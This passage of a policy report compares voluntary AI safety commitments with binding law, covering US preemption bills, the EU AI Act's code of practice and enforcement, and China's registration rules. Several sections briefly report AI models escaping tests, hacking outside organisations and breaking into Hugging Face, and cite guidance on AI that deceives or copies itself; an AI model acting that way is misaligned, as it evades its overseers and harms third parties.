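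The argument about coverage is harder to answer. The six companies in the Accord do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, or any Chinese developer. A company that expects to fail an audit has the most reason not to sign, so a voluntary scheme tends to miss the developers it is most needed for. A law applies to them too, at least if they have something to lose in the country that passed it.

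The other main advantage of law is supposed to be its penalties, but how well they deter violations depends on their size. If a company could save $20 million by skipping an audit, Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would still leave it $19 million better off, even if it was certain to get caught. A fine of $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act, would equal the saving in 20 days. When the fine is small, the company may fear bad publicity more than the law, and breaking the Accord would bring much of the same publicity.

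Binding rules also hold up better than voluntary commitments when incentives change, and incentives in frontier AI are changing fast. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives under that much financial pressure may find reasons to reinterpret a promise they sincerely intend to keep.

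Some binding rules are easier to undo than others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo because Congress has to repeal it, although an administration can still choose not to enforce it.

These arguments support binding rules for duties that are already well understood, such as reporting incidents and letting auditors see records. Voluntary schemes are better suited to practices that developers are still working out, such as monitoring thousands of agents at once. The Accord makes audits voluntary, although other industries have had mandatory audits for decades.

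### Securities and deception law

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even if it never becomes a regulation. Suppose a company announces that an outside auditor will check its monitoring of AI models every year. It hires an auditor the first year, skips the audit the second year, and keeps telling the public that the audits continue.

Administration officials expect securities law to deal with this. According to Curi, Kupor and others believe the securities-law implications of outside audits and direct reports to the board are serious enough to rival traditional government oversight. American law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important to the value of their shares. If a company's monitoring failed and its shares fell when the truth about the audits came out, investors could sue for their losses. They would have to show that executives knew the company's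 statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true.

Reports to the board create a second risk. In Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no real effort to oversee a critical danger or who ignore clear warnings of one. After the two 737 MAX crashes, a judge allowed such a suit against Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Under the Accord, an AI company's directors would have a committee and audit reports, so they would struggle to claim later that they had not been warned.

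This makes Kupor's view more reasonable than it first sounds, but securities law exists to protect investors. If an AI system harmed people without affecting the share price, shareholders would have no losses to sue over. Shareholders also sue only after the damage is done. And courts often treat vague or hopeful statements as too general to mislead anyone, so a judge might see a promise to "aim" for something the same way.

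Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including broken promises to customers. It usually starts by getting an order that requires the company to stop the deceptive practice, and the company faces large penalties if it violates the order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after breaking promises about privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it. An AI company that advertised audits it had stopped doing could face the same process if the FTC's leaders chose to pursue it.

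Both kinds of law punish a company for misleading people about a promise, but they do much less about a company that openly abandons one. If the company in the example had announced before the second year that it was ending its audits, it would have deceived nobody. Anthropic announced its change of policy in February, so these laws would have been little help to anyone trying to hold it to the old version.

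State law narrows this gap slightly. Under SB 53, a large developer that includes its Accord promises in its published safety framework must follow them for as long as they remain there. If it skipped a promised audit, California's attorney general could seek a penalty without having to show that anyone had relied on the promise. This gives companies a reason to leave the Accord out of their frameworks, so it would be worth checking in January whether any of them mention it.

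### Government contracts

A government that buys AI can put the promise in a contract. An agency might agree to use a model only if an independent auditor has examined the developer's controls in the past year. The developer would then have to certify that the audit took place. If it knowingly lied to get paid, the False Claims Act would let the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties. On a $200 million contract, the most that the Pentagon offered each of four AI companies in 2025, damages could reach $600 million if a court decided that the whole contract had been worthless. Employees can also bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which gives whistleblowers a stronger incentive than any of the state AI laws do.

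Officials can write such conditions without waiting for Congress and revise them with each new contract. But the conditions bind only companies that want government contracts, and the government can use them for its own ends, including against a company's own restrictions. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

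### Liability and insurance

Voluntary commitments also affect what courts expect of a company after an accident. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. Once six leading developers have promised outside audits, a seventh that made no such promise and never hired an auditor will look careless. A company can also be liable when the whole industry takes too little care. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

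Insurers could apply this pressure before an accident. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion and estimates the chance of a full claim at 0.5% a year. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so the premium has to be higher than that. If audited controls reduced the chance to 0.3%, the expected loss would fall to $3 million, and the insurer could cut the premium by up to $2 million. It could also refuse to cover a company that had not been audited.

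That works only if the insurer can estimate the risk, and for frontier AI it mostly can't. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Insurance also does little about the worst cases. A pandemic could cause losses far greater than any policy or any company's assets, so neither the company nor its insurer would bear the full cost, and the premium would be too low for the risk. Insurance is therefore better suited to harm from agents that break into a customer's systems than to harm from biological weapons.

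### Turning a promise into a statute

Legislators can also make a voluntary practice mandatory. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and in 2025 California's SB 53 made this a legal duty for large developers. By then several companies had shown that the practice was workable, which made it harder for others to call the duty impossible. In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet binding rules.

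According to Mascellino, the Accord's text also suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. But nothing in the Accord triggers that change, and more than three years after companies promised the Biden White House that they would act until regulation arrived, there is still no federal statute on frontier AI. A voluntary scheme can delay legislation, because opponents of a bill can argue that companies already do what it would require. David Sacks responded to the Accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

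Congress would also have to add much to the Accord's text. If it enacted the four layers as written, a company could comply by hiring a lenient auditor, showing the auditor very little and sending the report to an agreeable board. A useful statute would specify who qualifies as an auditor, which records and models the auditor can see, when the audit must finish and what the company has to publish. It would also need to cover developers that never signed the Accord.

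Hassabis's plan moves from voluntary to mandatory review but sets no date for the change. A law could set one. For instance, Congress could pass an audit requirement now that takes effect in 2028 unless every large developer has published the findings of an independent audit by then. The six signatories would keep the flexibility they want for another year and have a strong reason to persuade Microsoft, Amazon and the other large developers to join them.

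## Federal law and state law

If Congress made audits compulsory, it would also have to decide whether Illinois could still enforce the annual audit it will require from 2028. Almost every federal proposal raises this issue of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

### Four ways to write preemption

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. If a federal statute doesn't mention state law, judges have to work out how much of it Congress meant to displace. Congress can avoid this by stating its intent in the statute, and it has roughly four options.

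Suppose Congress requires large frontier developers to have a compliance audit every two years, while Illinois requires one every year.

- A floor. The federal rule is a minimum, and states may ask for more. Illinois keeps its annual audit. The federal minimum wage works this way.
- A ceiling. States may copy the federal rule but not go beyond it. Illinois could require an audit every two years and have its own attorney general enforce the duty, but it would lose the annual audit. Federal law on medical devices works roughly like this.
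- Displacement of the whole field. Only the federal government may regulate the subject. Illinois loses its audit, its incident reports and its whistleblower protections, even if Congress wrote no rule on whistleblowers. Nuclear safety is the standard example.
- Displacement of named functions. Congress lists what states may no longer regulate. If auditing is on the list, Illinois loses its audit. If the list contains only incident reporting, the audit survives.

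A federal law that displaces state law only for a list of functions can still displace a lot, depending on how the list is worded. The word "safety" alone would cover nearly everything in the three state laws. Displacement of a whole field can also be narrower than it sounds. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. A state whose AI safety audit requirement was displaced might similarly try to reenact it as a protection for investors.

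### Why an executive order is not enough

President Trump wants one national standard for AI, but he can't create it by executive order, because an order only directs how federal agencies use their existing powers. If Trump ordered states to stop auditing AI developers, Illinois could continue, and a court would look for an act of Congress that gave him that authority. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, even to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

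The executive order of December 2025 therefore works indirectly. Its task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could argue that a state AI law places too heavy a burden on trade between states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

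The White House needs Congress to displace state AI laws outright, and Congress refused twice in 2025. In the summer, Republican leaders tried to pass a moratorium that would have displaced every state law aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in its place, according to the legal think tank LawAI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Later that year, Republicans dropped a similar block from the annual defence bill after state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders objected (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that "both sides are kind of dug in".

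### Reverse federalism and its critics

Under the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states would first pass laws that mirror one another, and Congress would then adopt what those laws have in common and displace the state versions. The order is often the opposite, with Congress setting a standard that states then carry out.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists the elements that states should share: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. Lehane warns that additions could bring "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that costs developers money they could spend on safety. States could still experiment in other areas, such as protecting young people and managing AI's demand for electricity.

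Lehane also argues that states shouldn't run highly technical reviews, because federal experts have better resources and access to classified systems. This is the strongest argument for a national standard, because a model's ability to attack a power grid doesn't vary by state, and there are too few qualified evaluators to test for it twice.

The complaint that state laws create a patchwork is weaker, at least for now. The three state laws share most of their wording, and a company can meet all their deadlines for incident reports by meeting the shortest one. The laws also apply to only a handful of companies, which can afford lawyers. The complaint would become more serious if 20 states each required a different audit.

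Under reverse federalism, it is hard to know when the states have finished developing the rules that Congress would adopt. If Congress had copied California's SB 53 in the autumn of 2025 and preempted state laws, New York could not have shortened the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and Illinois could not have required an outside audit, which OpenAI now considers essential.

In a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan identifies another timing problem. Congress can displace state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal system that replaces it may need years to develop tests and train assessors, and developers might have no working rules in the meantime. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which four years later still has no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Congress could avoid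 this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working.

In June, Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It also wanted preemption to be "surgical", so that states could still regulate child safety, consumer protection and other matters outside the federal law. The required strength was a demanding condition, because Anthropic's framework includes ways to block or deter dangerous models, which none of the three state laws has.

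Even under Anthropic's condition, a state could not add to a federal law it thought too weak on catastrophic risk. For this reason, the civil society groups that wrote to Senate leaders in September wanted the federal law to be a floor, which states could exceed. A floor is the safest choice for anyone who expects Congress to pass a weak law or let a good one go out of date. But companies would still face differing state rules, and many supporters of a federal law want relief from those rules most.

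### The Great American AI Act

Representative Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Representative Trahan wanted more oversight of AI. Their discussion draft of 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, combined new duties for frontier developers with limited preemption. It also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier rules as the most important part for many developers.

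For three years, the bipartisan AI draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on its use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that period began in January 2027, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until 2030.

The line between development and deployment is hard to draw. A law against using AI to reject job applicants clearly concerns deployment, and one on how companies train their models concerns development. SB 53 concerns both, since developers must plan for risks during training and publish a report at release. DLA Piper thought the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the draft would also displace a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, the Washington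 Examiner reported.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft. LawAI called it a compromise and advised Congress not to pass it as written, but thought a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the two sponsors turned the frontier part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would displace state law on specific functions rather than on everything about AI development. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, rules for people and businesses that use AI, and rules for their own purchasing.

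The summary names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read to exempt existing laws. The bill should state explicitly whether it displaces existing laws and what happens to state whistleblower protections. Whistleblower protection is not on the list of displaced functions, so California's rules probably survive. If a judge treated them as part of incident reporting, however, employees could lose them without a federal replacement, since the summary describes none.

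In exchange, the country would get a law stronger than the state laws in several ways. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to model weights and any loss of control, apparently even if no one had been hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The states mostly let companies decide what their frameworks contain.

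The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, so the government could not send another letter like the June export-control letter to Anthropic unless it gave a different reason.

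The bill's size thresholds would leave a gap in audit requirements, however. Suppose a company has $2 billion in annual revenue, has spent $600 million on AI over three years, and trains one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under Illinois law, it is a large developer and needs an annual audit. It would fall below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold, so it would need no federal audit, and Illinois could no longer require one. The under secretary could not fix this, because the bill would allow the under secretary only to raise the thresholds.

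The sponsors argue mainly for uniform rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Trahan promising developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, calls the bill imperfect and only a first step. But states could not go further on audits or incident reports, and the summary mentions no expiry date like the one in the June draft.

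### Outlines from Cantwell and from the House

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists them:

1. Enforceable federal safety standards for development and deployment.
2. Continuous testing and audits to check that developers meet the standards.
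3. Transparency and accountability, with consequences for failures.
4. Public-private partnerships for the public good.
5. Protection for children, support for workers, and human oversight of important AI decisions.
6. US-led global cooperation on common standards.

The standards agency NIST would write the standards and update them regularly. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards. This goes further than the FRONTIER Act, whose annual audits aren't tied to releases. Open-source models would have separate standards.

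None of the six principles mentions state law. If Congress enacted them without a preemption clause, states could probably add stricter rules, as long as developers could comply with both sets. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) replies that a federal framework has to be a "unifying, preemptive statute", because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork is costly and confusing.

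Another House group, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, announced an outline for a broad bipartisan AI safety law on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk, with the usual thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

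Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves instead of getting a licence. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the independent evaluators. The judge would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good rules on company security and ways to handle containment failures and automated research.

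On state law, the leaked draft mostly resembles the FRONTIER Act, and it leaves child safety laws in place. But it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Suppose a model starts giving customers working instructions for making a pathogen, and California's attorney general asks a state judge to stop the company from offering it there. The FRONTIER Act preserves general state laws, so the case could probably go ahead. Under the draft, the judge could not suspend the model on those grounds, and California would have to wait for the Commerce Department to go to federal court. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

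The draft would also be hard to update. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, and states could not do so in its place, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, said that a law that displaces many state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that "can evolve in time".

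*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson first defended the draft as representing the company's June framework. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough". By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

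The argument resumed in December. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that the team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the text himself. He acknowledged mistakes and described the document as less than a formal bill.

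That account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first statement. The June framework did include some of what critics disliked, offering court enforcement and limits on the agency's discretion as options. But it also proposed that the government rate evaluators and act on a "significant" risk, whether or not the risk was imminent. By Anthropic's own June condition, then, the leaked draft was too weak to justify displacing state law, and a bar on state courts isn't "surgical" either.

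| Proposal | Effect on state law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Blocks laws specifically about model development for three years | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Displaces duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits, verification and incident reports | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two House committees |
| Cantwell's principles | Not mentioned in the six principles | Outline from October |
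| Anthropic's draft | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, but also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Leaked in October, with revisions promised |

### The next Congress

Congress made little progress on any of these proposals before the elections. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's electricity costs, as News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) put it. The House had recorded no action on the FRONTIER Act since sending it to committee. If the act hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce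 it.

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the differing state laws to remain in place after the Democratic victories, but think the victories could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Cantwell's principles are also likely to have more influence, because she is the committee's senior Democrat and the majority's senior member usually becomes chair.

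Democrats still can't pass a law alone if the president opposes it. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) sees an appetite for heavy-handed regulation among the new members. But he points out that a bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

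Any federal law will therefore probably need Republican support, and preemption is the most obvious thing Democrats can offer in return. In June, The Next Web reported that Congress was already discussing a trade of preemption for online safety legislation. A Congress that Democrats control looks much less likely to repeat the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost nothing in return for preempting state laws.

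## How the European Union, China and other countries have designed their rules

Developers that sell frontier models in the EU have had binding duties since 2 August 2025. The duties come from a short chapter on general-purpose models in the AI Act, a 2024 law that also covers subjects such as hiring software and deepfakes. The European Commission enforces this chapter through its AI Office, so a frontier developer deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones.

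### A model's path through the AI Act

The hypothetical developer in the earlier example trained a model using 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and had $300 million in revenue. It had no duties under the American state laws, but in Europe it has the full set. Suppose it settles the design of the training run on 4 January, trains the model until April and plans a European release on 1 June.

1. Notification. The developer has two weeks from the day it knows that the run will cross the compute threshold. Its engineers can work that out from the design, so the notice is due by 18 January, perhaps before training starts. If the developer disputes the model's status and the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a weak argument buys no time.
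2. Evaluation. The developer must test the model with state-of-the-art tools and document the results. Some tests must be adversarial, which means that people try to make the model misbehave, for instance by disguising a request for help with a pathogen. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, does not require an outside evaluator.
3. Risk mitigation. The developer must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including any that arise during development.
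4. Incident reporting. It must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act sets no number of days.
5. Security. It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure, for example against someone who tries to steal the weights.

The EU's category of systemic risk is wider than catastrophic risk in American proposals. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattack, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A model that is very good at manipulating voters could therefore pose a systemic risk in Europe without coming near the American threshold for catastrophic risk.

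The developer also has the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. It must keep technical documentation, give some of it to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If it is based outside the EU, it needs a representative there. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

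None of these steps requires the EU's approval, so if the developer has done its work by 1 June, it can release the model that day. In this respect, the EU's rules are closer to California's than to the mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan.

### The code of practice

The act leaves many details open. It calls for "state of the art" testing, for example, but doesn't specify how many tests to run or who should run them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts whom the Commission appointed, fills in such details. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the safety chapter say the work took nine months.

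A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. It also files a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it promises not to go ahead if the model fails them.

The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", according to CSIS. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category quite well, and OpenAI notified the EU of it under the AI Act, according to reporting linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs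 pratiques de sécurité*.

Outside evaluation was the most disputed part of the code. CSIS reports that industry thought requiring it went beyond the act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final version requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Because such experts are scarce, the second exception could apply in many of the cases the rule covers.

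### What it means to sign

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw at any time, but the duties in the act still apply to it. A company that doesn't sign has to show the European Commission that it meets those duties in some other adequate way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. When the Commission oversees signatories, it concentrates on whether they follow the code.

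A company has no duties under the White House Accord unless it joins, whereas a company that doesn't sign the European code must still comply with EU rules and only loses the easier way to do so.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon are not in the Accord. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list; it announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because the code went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

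Congress could copy this arrangement fairly easily. A statute would set the duties, and experts would write a code that companies could follow or replace with something equally good. The AI Office has to review its code at least every two years, which is slow for this industry but much faster than most legislatures amend statutes. One weakness is that signatories can decline an updated version. They would still have to comply with the act, but the dispute over what it requires would start again.

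### Powers, fines and staff

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. During that year it treated signatories that hadn't fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes talks with companies, called technical compliance dialogues, as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". If talks are not enough, the office can demand information, access a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risk. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that refuses can be fined.

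The maximum fine under the European rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €5 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €150 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation. Below €500 million in turnover, the €15 million maximum applies, so small frontier developers face a higher maximum fine than they would under a pure percentage. For the developer in the example, 3% would be only about $9 million, while €15 million is more than 5% of its revenue.

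The office has very few staff for the powers it holds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If all 36 worked 44 weeks a year on nothing but assessments, they could complete about 57 a year of the size of METR's study of Anthropic, which took 28 person-weeks. Assessing twenty models for five kinds of systemic risk each would require 100 such assessments. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, but it doesn't replace full-time evaluators.

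For most models, then, the office will have to rely on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter to EU leaders whose signers object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office enforces the law using definitions it has little power over. One company may stop testing for pathogen risks after a week and another after two months, and neither has to present this as a decision and defend it. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare but would not show which choice was right.

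Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. This resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, except that a public authority would send them.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading, and that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then.

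The Commission's tone changed after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that officials had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

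By December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

It is legally unclear whether the act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The incidents happened during tests, and one model in the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's internal research model.

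The Commission can respond that the same law requires developers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of their models, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger for a model that the company later sold, or was already selling, in Europe than for one it never meant to release, which the exemption may well cover.

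American legislators can avoid this dispute by naming internal models in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does where it grants the power to suspend models. The Act's testing and reporting duties should be just as explicit about internal models.

### The 2026 amendments

The EU also amended the AI Act, mainly to simplify it, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

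The schedule for the frontier rules did not change, and the AI Office gained some authority. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company develops both. One office can therefore examine both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model underneath it. The EU did not retreat from its rules for frontier models, although people in the American debate often cite Europe's retreat from its own rules as a reason not to regulate.

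### China's registration system

China regulates services more than models. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory.

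In China, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). This requirement covers almost any popular chatbot. The company tests its model, or hires someone to test it, and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there review the file and may question the model themselves before sending the file to the national regulator. In practice, this process takes place before launch. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services.

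The technical standard GB/T 45654-2025 specifies what companies should test. Its earlier version, from February 2024, listed 31 risks under five headings, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

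No American proposal has pass marks this clear. China can set them because refusals are easy to count and its officials care mostly about content. The same marks would be a poor safeguard against a biological weapon, because the hypothetical model in the earlier example, whose filters failed in one attempt out of twenty, would barely pass.

If a service breaks the rules, the authorities can order the company to fix or suspend it. They can also have foreign services blocked. The Interim Measures set no fines of their own but refer to other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal data.

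### Chinese rules and guidance on catastrophic risk

Chinese texts do discuss catastrophic risk, but mostly in documents that don't bind anyone. It helps to separate three kinds:

- Binding rules. The Interim Measures are mainly about content, data and users' rights. Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require companies to mark AI-generated content. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but in general terms.
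- Guidance. The preface to the February 2024 standard told companies to watch for AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and for its use in making malware or biological weapons. None of the 31 risks that companies had to test for named those dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, goes further. It covers the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that escapes human control.
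- Company commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. Zhipu AI had signed the international ones in Seoul that May.

The boundary between the first two is blurred in practice. The standard is officially "recommended", but officials use it to judge registrations, so a company that ignores it may never launch. The governance framework is not tied to any such procedure. China could require tests for dangerous capabilities without a new law by adding them to the standard, which companies must already satisfy to register.

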